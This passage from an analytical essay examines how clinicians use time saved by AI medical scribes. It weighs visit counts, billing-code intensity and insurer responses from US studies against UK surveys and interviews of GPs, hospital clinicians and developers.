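Clinicians who saved more documentation time did not clearly add more visits. Primary care saved twice as much time as the medical specialties but showed no clear rise in visits, though its estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Women saved 19.9 minutes and men 10.8, yet both added about half a visit a week.

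The additional visits were unevenly spread across types of clinician. When each group is weighted by its number of adopters, nurse practitioners and physician assistants supplied about 45% of the additional visits, although they were 11% of adopters. Attending (fully trained) physicians were 87% of adopters and also supplied about 45%. By this estimate, a typical attending physician with a scribe saw perhaps one more patient a month.

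Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure how clinicians used the sixteen minutes saved on documentation. Most of that time seems to have been spent outside the record, because total record time fell by only 2.6 minutes less than documentation time did. According to Becker's *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?*, Rotenstein thinks clinicians probably put the time into messages, chart review and contact with other members of the team. Some of them surely did, but messages and chart review mostly happen inside the record, so they are unlikely to have absorbed most of the saving.

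### A time budget

A rough calculation can show whether the extra visits account for the saved time. If a clinician using an AI scribe has 20 scheduled hours a week, saving 13.4 minutes per eight hours frees 33.5 minutes a week. An extra 0.49 of a half-hour visit would take 14.7 of those minutes. The remaining 18.8 minutes, spread over 27 patients, would give each about 42 seconds.

The study doesn't report scheduled hours or visit length, so both assumptions should be varied. If visits last half an hour, 27 of them would fill only 13.5 hours. Each extra visit also adds record work. These clinicians did about three and a half hours of after-hours record work for every eight scheduled hours, or roughly 13 minutes per half-hour visit.

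| Assumptions | Record time saved, minutes per week | Taken by extra visits | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scheduled hours, 30-minute visits | 33.5 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| Same hours, 20-minute visits | 33.5 | 9.8 | 23.7 |
| Same hours, 60-minute visits | 33.5 | 29.4 | 4.1 |
| Same hours, 30-minute visits plus 13 minutes of record work each | 33.5 | 21.1 | 12.4 |
| 13.5 scheduled hours, 30-minute visits | 22.6 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
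| 32 scheduled hours, 30-minute visits | 53.6 | 14.7 | 38.9 |
| First row, with the smallest saving and most visits in the confidence intervals | 22.8 | 24.3 | −1.5 |
| First row, with the largest saving and fewest visits | 44.3 | 5.1 | 39.2 |

In most rows some time is left over, which is mild evidence that extra visits did not use all the time saved. But across the confidence intervals, the share used for extra visits ranges from about an eighth to slightly more than all of it. The share also differs greatly between specialties. On the first row's assumptions, primary care clinicians saved about 62 minutes a week and used 5 for extra visits, while those in medical specialties saved 25 and used 20.

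The budget only compares averages, so it can't establish that any of the saved time went to extra visits. The clinicians who saved time may not be the ones who saw more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some extra visits filled slots that were already open, which might not have required any saved time. Clinicians could have spent the remaining time talking with patients, but they could also have spent it on the phone to a pharmacy, teaching, or eating lunch.

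### More units per visit at UCSF

In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied income as well as visits, using 1.2 million outpatient encounters with 1,565 UCSF physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. A scribe was adopted by 698 of the physicians, again with no requirement to see more patients. UCSF also supplied 552 of the adopters in the five-centre study, so the two results are not independent.

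Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than non-adopters and saw 0.80 more patients a week. UCSF puts these increases at 5.8% and 2.8%, so using RVUs to measure patient throughput would overstate the increase by a factor of about two.

The percentages imply a baseline of about 31 RVUs a week from 29 visits, or 1.09 per visit. At that rate, 0.80 extra visits would add 0.87 RVUs, slightly under half the gain. The rest came from more RVUs per visit. Holmgren and colleagues also estimated this part directly at 0.04 RVUs per encounter, or about 1.2 a week over 29 visits. That is a little more than the remainder, partly because the encounter-level analysis left out some visits, such as those whose notes had a second author.

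The estimate that extra visits explain roughly half of the additional RVUs is very uncertain. The confidence interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week, so they could explain almost none of the additional RVUs or nearly all of them. The estimated increase in RVUs per visit is more precise, and longer appointments don't explain it, because the researchers adjusted for the length of the encounter.

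The financial gain is small. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the UCSF gain is worth $3,044 per physician a year, or about $254 a month. The five-centre study found a gain of $167 a month in office-visit revenue, also at Medicare rates. Hannah Neprash, who led the earlier study of visit length and prescribing, said in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher* that a scribe costs $300 to $500 per user a month, and that organisations may press clinicians to add visits to recover that cost.

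In the five-centre study, the extra $167 a month came from about two added visits, or $79 per visit. At that rate, covering a subscription of $400 a month would take about five extra visits, more than twice what these clinicians added. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, which would lower the number of visits needed, but a finance director who wants the software to pay for itself still has a reason to consider scheduling more appointments.

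### Fuller records or higher bills

Medicare and other American insurers pay for office visits at five levels of complexity. A short, simple visit with a returning patient might earn 1.30 RVUs for the doctor's work, and a long, complex one might earn 2.80. The level depends on the time spent or on how difficult the medical decisions were, and the doctor's note is used as evidence of both.

Suppose a patient comes in about a sore knee and mentions being short of breath. The doctor asks about the patient's lung disease and changes an inhaler, but writes the note that evening and records only the knee. With an AI scribe, the note includes the inhaler change and the visit is billed at a higher level, so the health system gets paid for work the doctor was already doing. But if the doctor had only nodded at the remark and the software recorded an assessment of lung disease, the insurer would be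 paying for an assessment that never happened.

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, think the innocent explanation is often right, because busy clinicians leave out longstanding conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. Neprash and Paige Nong are more wary, and warned in a January 2026 analysis in JAMA Health Forum that scribes could end up "simply justifying a more lucrative service code for an otherwise identical office visit" (quoted by Becker's Physician Leadership). They were reasoning about likely effects, not studying insurance claims. Neprash adds that a scribe might turn a free preventive check into a visit about a medical problem, and the patient would find out from the bill.

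Total spending can rise in either case. PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) predicted that scribes would support higher-level coding, which "even if accurate" might raise the cost of care.

The UCSF researchers found no increase in the share of claims that insurers denied. Becker's Physician Leadership reports that Shreya Shah and Patricia Garcia of Stanford, who wrote a commentary published with the study, told the news site Medscape that scribes can raise financial productivity "without compromising billing integrity". Their assessment is too generous, because a detailed note makes a claim hard to deny whether or not the visit was more complex, and an insurer can also pay less without denying the claim. According to Dai and colleagues, the insurer Cigna has since October 2025 automatically paid for many level-4 and level-5 visits at one level lower unless the documentation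 clearly supports the higher one. The UCSF data end six months before this policy began.

Claims data from before and after adoption don't settle the question either. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* followed six large health systems that had announced their use of scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and by 12 to 20 for new patients. But the analysis has no comparison group, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Earlier work by Trilliant Health shows that the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% across physician offices between 2018 and 2023, when few offices had an AI scribe.

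Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it thinks fraud would require a conspiracy between software companies or among doctors at unrelated hospitals. But it could happen without one if several companies each designed their product to suggest the highest billing level the note can support, and tired doctors accepted the suggestion.

A better test is whether treatment matches the diagnosis. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an analysis of maternity care in which many patients had a diagnosis on their bill but never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment for it. The mismatch contributed to about $22 million in extra spending over 2023 and 2024, though this alone doesn't show that scribes caused it. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the signed note, which would show whether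 the note for the patient with the sore knee matches the visit.

Nong and Neprash are also leading a national study of Medicare claims, which McDill (2026) describes. It will compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes, and distinguish spending due to more visits from spending due to heavier coding. The researchers expected to finish in December 2026.

Higher billing codes bring in money without using any of the time saved, so a health system that recovers the cost of its AI scribes this way has less need to add visits. If insurers respond by cutting what they pay per visit, as Dai and colleagues expect, that income would shrink and health systems would again have more reason to add visits. Clinics without AI scribes would face the lower rates too.

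Incentives differ under Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private plans a sum for each member, and more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. A clinic whose contract gives it a share of that income can earn more by recording every condition a patient has, without adding appointments. Its doctors might have a financial reason to use the time they save for longer conversations with patients, though partly to collect diagnoses.

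### Practices where output affects pay

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studies a six-hospital academic network where doctors typically earn a base salary plus a bonus that depends largely on their work RVUs. The network gave 1,868 physicians access to a scribe in stages, without telling them the exact date in advance. Keen volunteers are therefore less likely to skew the results than in the five-centre study, where clinicians at four centres chose whether to have a scribe.

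Visits at the network rose by five or six per physician a month, or a little over one a week. The increase was larger than at the five centres or UCSF, as would be expected if doctors who can earn a bonus use spare time to see more patients. But the network may also differ in other ways, such as how many patients were waiting.

Work RVUs rose by about 35 a month. Aslim and colleagues report this as a 21% increase over the earlier average of 226.8, but it is 15%. Extra office visits can't explain most of the rise. Even if all six additional visits had been long, complex ones worth 2.80 RVUs each, they would have added fewer than 17. The rest must come from procedures and other services, or from higher billing codes on visits that would have happened anyway.

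Aslim and colleagues write that the higher complexity reflects "care that was actually delivered", because the scribe documents each visit more completely. They may be right, but they did not compare recordings with bills. Complex visits rose by about three a month, roughly half of the additional visits. If about half of all visits were already complex, that increase could have happened without any change in the share of visits that were complex.

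They also say that physicians moved time toward direct patient care, but they measured appointments, which show only throughput. The scribe's recordings got about three minutes longer per note as doctors gained experience. This doesn't establish that conversations got longer, because there are no recordings from before the scribe, and the average probably counts doctors who had not yet started using it as zero.

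Riverside Health, a nine-hospital system in Virginia, reports that work RVUs rose by 11% after it introduced a scribe in May 2024. But its chief medical information officer, Charles Frazier, told Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that doctors were not seeing more patients. He said they were keeping to schedule, so patients waited less. Neither Topol nor his critics say much about this use of saved time.

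Frazier credits more complete notes for the extra income and says this income "more than pays for" the software. Among returning patients, the share of level-4 visits rose by four percentage points and that of level-5 visits by one. This shift is too small to produce an 11% rise. Even if all five percentage points of visits had moved from 1.30 units to 2.80, the average visit would have gained only 0.075 units, or less than 6%. Riverside's figures come from its own analysis, and other changes at the same time, such as more procedures or new staff, could account for part of the increase.

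I.M. Matters (2025) describes a Massachusetts programme in which AI software drafted primary care notes and a remote human scribe checked them, finalised them and entered them in the record. After-hours work fell and financial productivity rose. *Large Language Models in Surgery* reports on what appears to be the same study, giving a 41.7% fall in after-hours work and a 12.1% rise in financial productivity within 50 days. The fall in after-hours work is much larger than any at the five academic centres, probably because the scribe did the checking. The doctors' gain therefore overstates the time saved by the whole team.

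Doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California, who care mostly for members of a prepaid health plan, have less reason to seek extra visits. AMA's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* reports that 7,260 of them used a scribe in 2.6 million encounters over 63 weeks, with significant reductions in note-taking time and evening work. The 15,000 hours average out to 21 seconds per encounter, which is too short to allow extra appointments, and few patients would notice it as extra conversation.

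### What doctors think they saved

Doctors usually feel that a scribe saves more time than that. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' impressions with the logs. They followed 310 UCSF physicians who started using a scribe between December 2024 and February 2025, 252 of whom answered a survey about 90 days later.

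In the survey, 86.5% of respondents said the scribe had reduced their documentation time. The logs also showed a reduction on average, with time on notes falling from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. But the savings individual doctors reported were not significantly associated with the savings in the logs. The model predicted that a doctor whose documentation time had not changed would have a 31% chance of reporting a significant decrease, and that a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour would have only a 43% chance.

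One explanation, which would also fit the UCLA trial, is that a scribe spares doctors the effort of remembering what each patient told them, and doctors perceive that relief as saved time. If a manager added an appointment to every session because nearly everyone in a clinic survey reported saving time, some doctors would have to see more patients without having saved any time. Adler-Milstein and colleagues point out that this could cancel the improvement in well-being.

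Most of the measured time savings went to doctors who had been slow at documentation. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest giving scribes to those doctors first, because they have the most time to gain. However, their after-hours work did not fall significantly more than other doctors' did. If a clinic also raised their visit targets, they could end up seeing more patients each day with about as much after-hours work as before.

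Researchers at Kaiser Permanente made this point more broadly in the editorial that JAMA published with the five-centre study. In extracts in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, they warn that health systems which rely on more visits to justify the cost "risk squandering the benefits of time savings". When judging whether scribes are worth the cost, they would also count the doctors who stay in their jobs and the costly errors avoided. They think researchers have measured what is easiest to count, and want studies to test whether the time saved improves patients' health and reaches the people who most need care.

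The five-centre study can't show whether the extra half visit a week was wasted, because it doesn't report which patients received the extra visits, how ill they were or how long they had waited.

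## What clinicians and developers say happens to the time

Clinic records don't show what happens to saved time after the clinician closes the record. Researchers in Britain have asked clinicians about this in surveys, focus groups and interviews. GPs mostly say they use the time to rest and finish earlier. Some hospital clinicians and AI developers expect managers to fill the time with more patients.

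### How clinicians would spend a free hour

The Health Foundation surveyed UK clinicians online from November 2023 to January 2024 about how they would use time freed by a new technology, and received 560 usable replies. Respondents first chose the one activity they would most likely spend the time on if the technology freed one hour a week, then chose up to three activities if it freed three hours.

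| Activity | Chose it for one free hour | Chose it for some of three free hours |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 27% | 46% |
| Less overtime | 17% | Not in the top three |
| Improving the service | 13% | 48% |
| Delivering education and training | Not in the top three | 40% |

The 27% in the table is a share of people, about 151 of the 560, while the 27% mentioned earlier is the share of freed time that clinicians allocated to patient care. The 46% who chose patient care would give it 106 minutes on average, or 59% of the three hours. Averaged over all respondents, including the majority who chose only other activities, that is about 49 minutes each, or 27% of the three hours.

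The match is a coincidence. The one-hour figure would also be a share of time if everyone spent the whole hour on the activity they picked, but a nurse who wanted to split the hour between patients and going home could choose only one. Answers about the three hours also varied a lot. Of those who would give patients some of the time, 28% said one hour and 24% said two. The Health Foundation warns against treating 27% as a general rule or an upper limit.

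Neither figure helps to decide between Topol and his critics, because "patient care" could mean an extra appointment or a longer conversation. The choice was also easier in the scenarios than it is in practice. Respondents had whole hours to allocate, whereas a scribe saves a minute or so at a time, and they could say how they would use the time without needing a manager's agreement.

The sample was self-selected. Professional bodies promoted the survey to their members and the Health Foundation shared it through its networks, so people interested in technology or workload were probably more likely to reply. Clinicians may also overstate how much time they would give to patients, because that answer sounds best. If so, the real share would be below 27% wherever clinicians could choose freely, though it could still be far above 27% where managers choose for them.

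In primary care, 27% of respondents said they would use one free hour to reduce their overtime, the most common choice, while 23% chose patient care. That gap could be due to chance even if all 560 respondents had worked in primary care, but it is consistent with what GPs said once they had real AI tools.

### What GPs say they did with the time

The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025), written with the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), combines a survey of 2,108 practising GPs with online focus groups. It reports that GPs used saved time primarily for self-care and rest, including working less overtime, rather than for the extra appointments policymakers hope for. In the conclusion, this becomes "most use saved time to reduce overtime and burnout".

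"Most" is not a count of the 2,108 GPs, because the survey did not ask what happened to the time saved. The RCGP's *GP Voice Survey* (2025) found that 28% of the GPs used AI, and that 57% of the users who listed their tasks used it for notes and other clinical documentation. The other AI questions covered what would persuade GPs to adopt these tools, what worried them and where AI might be most useful.

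The finding about rest comes from the focus groups. The Nuffield Trust's summary doesn't give the number of GPs who took part, and its article *AI* mentions only "smaller groups of doctors". "Most" can therefore describe only the GPs in those discussions, and it can't be converted into a percentage of GPs in the country.

The GPs' account is still plausible, because many have plenty of overtime to cut. More than a third of those in the RCGP survey worked over 40 hours a week, often beyond their contracts. But GPs also have an interest in telling policymakers that AI won't produce more appointments, because officials who believe this are less likely to demand them. Optum UK's part-funding of the focus groups is less of a concern, since a finding that saved time goes to rest does little to help sell health technology.

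The RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) quotes a senior GP who thought a scribe saved about 60 minutes of administration a day. Observers in general practice measured a saving of 42.7 seconds per consultation, so saving 60 minutes would take 84 consultations. This GP may have been unusually slow at writing notes, or may have overestimated the saving, as many doctors at UCSF seem to have done. If focus group participants also overestimated how much time they saved, they could not reliably say where all of it went.

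Another focus group participant said the scribe improved rapport, because a GP who isn't concentrating on notes can look at the patient and notice nonverbal cues. This takes none of the saved time, so patients may benefit even if GPs use that time to go home earlier.

Other evidence from GPs is more about whether they save time than about how they use it. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* describes an August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs recruited through the website Doctors.net.uk. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 80% said it reduced their documentation time and 70% said it reduced their cognitive load. Most of the 141 used a product made by Heidi Health.

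Heidi Health's *A new research report by Modality Partnership* goes further, reporting that after-hours administration fell by 61% among 47 GPs in a 25-day trial. This would support the focus groups if it were reliable, but the trial covered about 2,800 consultations, or about 60 per GP. If the GPs used the scribe only in those consultations, each used it for the equivalent of two or three busy days, which is too little to explain a 61% fall over 25 days. The claim also comes from the company selling the product, and the American studies that used computer logs found much smaller changes in after-hours work.

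### Who answered the surveys

Only 4.95% of the RCGP members who were invited completed the survey. If 28% of GPs who replied use AI but only 20% of those who didn't reply do, the true figure would be 20.4%, because those who didn't reply outnumber those who did by about nineteen to one. The RCGP weighted the English replies by age, gender and region, but this corrects the bias only if GPs of the same age, gender and region are equally likely to use AI whether or not they reply.

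The surveys roughly agree on how many GPs use AI for notes. In the RCGP survey, 57% of AI users, or about 16% of all respondents, used it for this purpose. The Doctors.net.uk survey, which recruited GPs differently in the same month, found that 14% used an ambient scribe. The two questions were not identical, but the similar results make a large error in either less likely. The finding about rest has no second source to corroborate it.

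The focus groups have another limitation that a larger sample would not fix, because GPs could describe how AI changed their own day but not necessarily anyone else's. The Health Foundation cites a study of electronic prescribing in four English practices, where time spent on repeat prescriptions rose at some stages and fell at others, and clinical and administrative staff did not share the savings equally. A GP who leaves half an hour earlier with the help of an AI scribe may not know whether a secretary now spends longer correcting letters.

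### The regulator's survey

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, reported more encouraging results in *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026). More than one in four doctors said a change at work in the past year had helped them provide good care, with AI and better patient information systems among the most cited changes.

The survey behind this announcement shows a smaller role for AI. In the GMC's *SoMEP Barometer survey 2025 report* (2026), 26% of 4,606 doctors reported a helpful change and 58% reported none. The 26% covers every kind of change, from rotas to record systems, so the proportion who credited AI must be smaller. The GMC adds in a footnote that many of the doctors who praised technology meant encompass, an electronic record system that had just reached every health trust in Northern Ireland.

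Northern Ireland probably also had too much influence on the result. The GMC invited extra doctors from there in its first round. It then weighted the replies by age, registration status, ethnicity and place of qualification, but the list doesn't include the country where doctors work. A system used only in Northern Ireland could therefore look more prominent than it would in a balanced UK sample.

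Extra staff deserve at least as much credit as technology for the improvement. The GMC report calls increased staffing a key driver and says that it allowed some doctors to spend more time with each patient. In *Driving improvements*, Kilroy also points out that doctors most often cited staffing and workplace planning, including better rotas and protected time. Kilroy is medical director of RLDatix, a software company, and so might have been expected to emphasise technology instead.

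About 5% of the doctors the GMC invited took part, about the same share as in the RCGP survey. The GMC also interviewed 40 doctors about what they meant by sufficient care. They wanted it to be timely, but also to include listening closely to patients and attending to their emotional and social needs. Many doctors therefore want what both sides of the dispute want, and would have to choose between timeliness and attention if the saved time were too short for both.

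AI may not save some doctors any time. In an earlier set of interviews, reported in the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, most doctors saw AI as a way to save time or use it better. But some did not trust certain diagnostic and decision-support systems and spent more time checking the results. This checking is the hidden work that Jongsma and colleagues warned about.

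### What patients were able to say

The largest recent survey of the public about scribes was a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, which the patients' body Healthwatch England commissioned in April 2026. Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026) describes the poll, which ran alongside a call for patients' own stories. It was designed to find out whether people knew about scribes and supported their wider use, not whether doctors had more time for them, although patients could report this.

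People preferred doctors to ask for consent to use AI. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), one patient describes learning by chance, a few days after an appointment, that the surgery was using AI, and says "I felt violated". A volunteered story can't show how common this is, but it does show that a doctor who stops typing and looks at the patient may still damage the relationship. A patient who later discovers that AI was taking the notes may see the extra eye contact more as concealment than as attention.

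### What Sauerbrei's interviewees expected

Sauerbrei, whose theory of the efficient doctor-patient relationship appeared earlier, also interviewed 11 clinicians who had used AI and 10 developers. They mostly discussed diagnostic tools, such as software that measures the heart or finds polyps during an endoscopy, rather than scribes. She started with people connected to a cardiology tool, then used snowball sampling, in which interviewees can suggest others. This is a sensible way to find people with rare experience, but they tend to know one another and may think alike.

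The developers mainly wanted higher throughput and fewer errors. Unless Sauerbrei prompted them, they did not treat a better relationship with patients as a particularly important aim. One talked about cutting the review of a patient's video from as much as an hour to ten minutes, so that a reader could review six patients an hour instead of one. Clinicians also valued speed and accuracy but gave more weight to the relationship with patients.

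Developers' priorities partly reflect what their customers want. Hospitals that buy software want it to fit the way their clinics already run, because changing that would involve regulators, trials and many different staff. One start-up developer described being permanently about 18 months from bankruptcy. A company in that position has little reason to design a product for longer conversations with patients unless hospital managers ask for it.

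An AI tool that fits into existing clinic routines may free no time. One clinician said that after the introduction of AI, "The clinics run exactly the same". The software supplied an extra piece of information within the usual appointment, which the clinician considered an advantage. Patients may get a better diagnosis from such a tool, but there is no saved time for managers to reallocate.

Views did not divide neatly between clinicians and developers. A clinician in cancer care welcomed AI that would let each clinician read more scans, while a compliance manager at an AI company worried about "adding another 100 cases to the load" of a radiologist. A developer of radiotherapy software thought clinicians might instead spend the saved time on more complicated treatment plans, for example by outlining lymph nodes that they now leave out, which would improve care without longer conversations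 or more patients.

### Two minutes and a boulder

An interviewee who thought AI could save two minutes in a 25-minute examination gave the clearest prediction that managers would take the time. Clinicians could use those minutes to explain things to the patient, and the interviewee thought the time would be helpful at first. But if the saving proved consistent, management would notice it and it would "just then disappear".

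Here someone inside the system makes the same argument as Sparrow and Hatherley, but the remark is a forecast, not an account of something that had happened. The interviewee may also not have been speaking only as a clinician. Sauerbrei labels the same person a clinician beside this remark and an AI developer and clinical researcher elsewhere in the thesis.

The prediction is also unusually likely to hold in this example. Software that takes over the same measurements in every scan saves about the same two minutes each time, so a manager can safely shorten the slot. A scribe's savings vary more from patient to patient, so staff who use one may keep the saved time for longer than this interviewee expected.

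The cancer clinician expected saved time to disappear for a different reason. When a new technology removes a bottleneck, the clinician said, clinicians do more work, demand rises and another bottleneck appears. The clinician compared medicine to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder uphill again each time it rolled back down. When the clinician's father practised medicine, a patient with a heart attack got bed rest and aspirin, but now a hospital can do 50 or 60 things.

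On the clinician's account, the same number of patients would create more work as medicine found more to offer each of them, so the saved time would fill up without any manager taking it away. This differs from the growth in referrals that can follow a shorter queue. If the clinician is right, protecting time from managers would not be enough to keep it free.

The comparison with Sisyphus is too gloomy, because his work achieved nothing, while medical work helps patients. A heart-attack patient is much better off with modern treatment than with aspirin and bed rest. The same clinician's centre was using AI and other technology to start treating the fastest-growing tumours within 15 days instead of the usual limit of 31. Those patients would gain a great deal from faster treatment even if the clinician stayed just as busy.

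Sauerbrei says another clinician confirmed this view, but that clinician made a milder claim, describing an "ebb and flow" with long waiting lists now and in some earlier years. If demand sometimes falls, a hospital could have periods when clinicians can use saved time to talk with patients, provided it doesn't cut staff or add appointments as soon as the pressure drops.

Some tools could save larger blocks of time. A developer described a heart test that could rule out disease in some patients and spare them a second, more unpleasant examination. The NHS would then save a whole examination slot, which is much easier to reuse than two minutes. The developer thought that American hospitals, which earn more by doing more tests, might use similar technology to justify extra examinations, which would take up time instead of freeing it.

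### Whether control over hours explains the difference

GPs say they kept the time AI saved them, while several of Sauerbrei's interviewees expected to lose it. One explanation is that GPs have more control over their working day. A GP partner, who co-owns the practice, can finish early without asking anyone, whereas a hospital clinician works through a list that someone else has booked. Many of the 17 experts the Health Foundation interviewed thought the system would require higher throughput, in contrast to how they thought staff should use the freed time. Sandy Jackson, a trainee in anaesthetics and intensive care, wanted clinicians to be able to "take 5 minutes and just breathe".

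The GMC survey offers some support. Among doctors who were satisfied with their work, 12% of GPs gave control over their daily routine as a reason, compared with 3% of doctors in training. But 12% is still a small share, and GPs were the least satisfied group overall. At least once a week, 77% of GPs worked beyond their rostered hours and 47% felt unable to cope with their workload. Doctors with real control over their hours would presumably not choose this, so GPs may be able to decide when they work but not how much work they have.

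Not all GPs are their own bosses. In the RCGP survey, 27% were partners, 26% were salaried and 25% were registrars, who are still training. If control determines who keeps the saved time, partners should keep more of it than salaried GPs and registrars. Neither the Nuffield Trust's summary nor the survey compares them. Salaried GPs may also be in a weak position to refuse extra appointments, since one in four GPs said they had looked for work in the past year and struggled to find a suitable post.

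Some GPs have more private control over the time they save because they obtained their AI tools themselves. Of the AI users in the RCGP survey, 37% used a tool supplied by their practice for notes and documentation, and 20% used one they had obtained themselves. A practice manager who didn't buy the software may not know that it saves any time, and can't fill that time with appointments if nobody reports it. Keeping the saving private would protect even a salaried GP, but only until the practice bought a scribe for everyone and began checking whether it was worth the money.

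The answers from the Health Foundation's trainees also fit this explanation. Given three free hours, they put patient care first, while respondents as a whole put service improvement slightly ahead of it. Junior staff may expect less freedom to do anything except see patients. But only 40 specialty trainees answered, and they also move between hospitals, which makes it harder to start and finish a project.

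Overtime could explain the difference just as well. If a scribe mainly shortens the notes a GP writes in the evening, the GP gains time to rest, whoever controls the schedule. Payment could also matter, because hospitals, unlike GPs, have a financial incentive to add new patients.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The GPs were describing what they had done with time saved mostly by tools that write notes and letters, while Sauerbrei's interviewees were predicting what managers would do with time saved mostly by diagnostic software. In interviews for the nine-site NHS evaluation, hospital staff who had used scribes didn't all report losing the time either. The GPs may also still be in the helpful interim described by the interviewee with the two-minute saving, before anyone has changed the booking template.

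A fairer test would compare partners and salaried GPs in the same practices, using the same scribe. Both groups would work under the same payment rules, so a difference in how much time they kept would be better evidence of the effect of control. The researchers would also need to record how much overtime each GP had worked before using the scribe, and to follow up after a year or two, when the practices had had time to change their appointments. The national evaluation now under way does not cover general practice.
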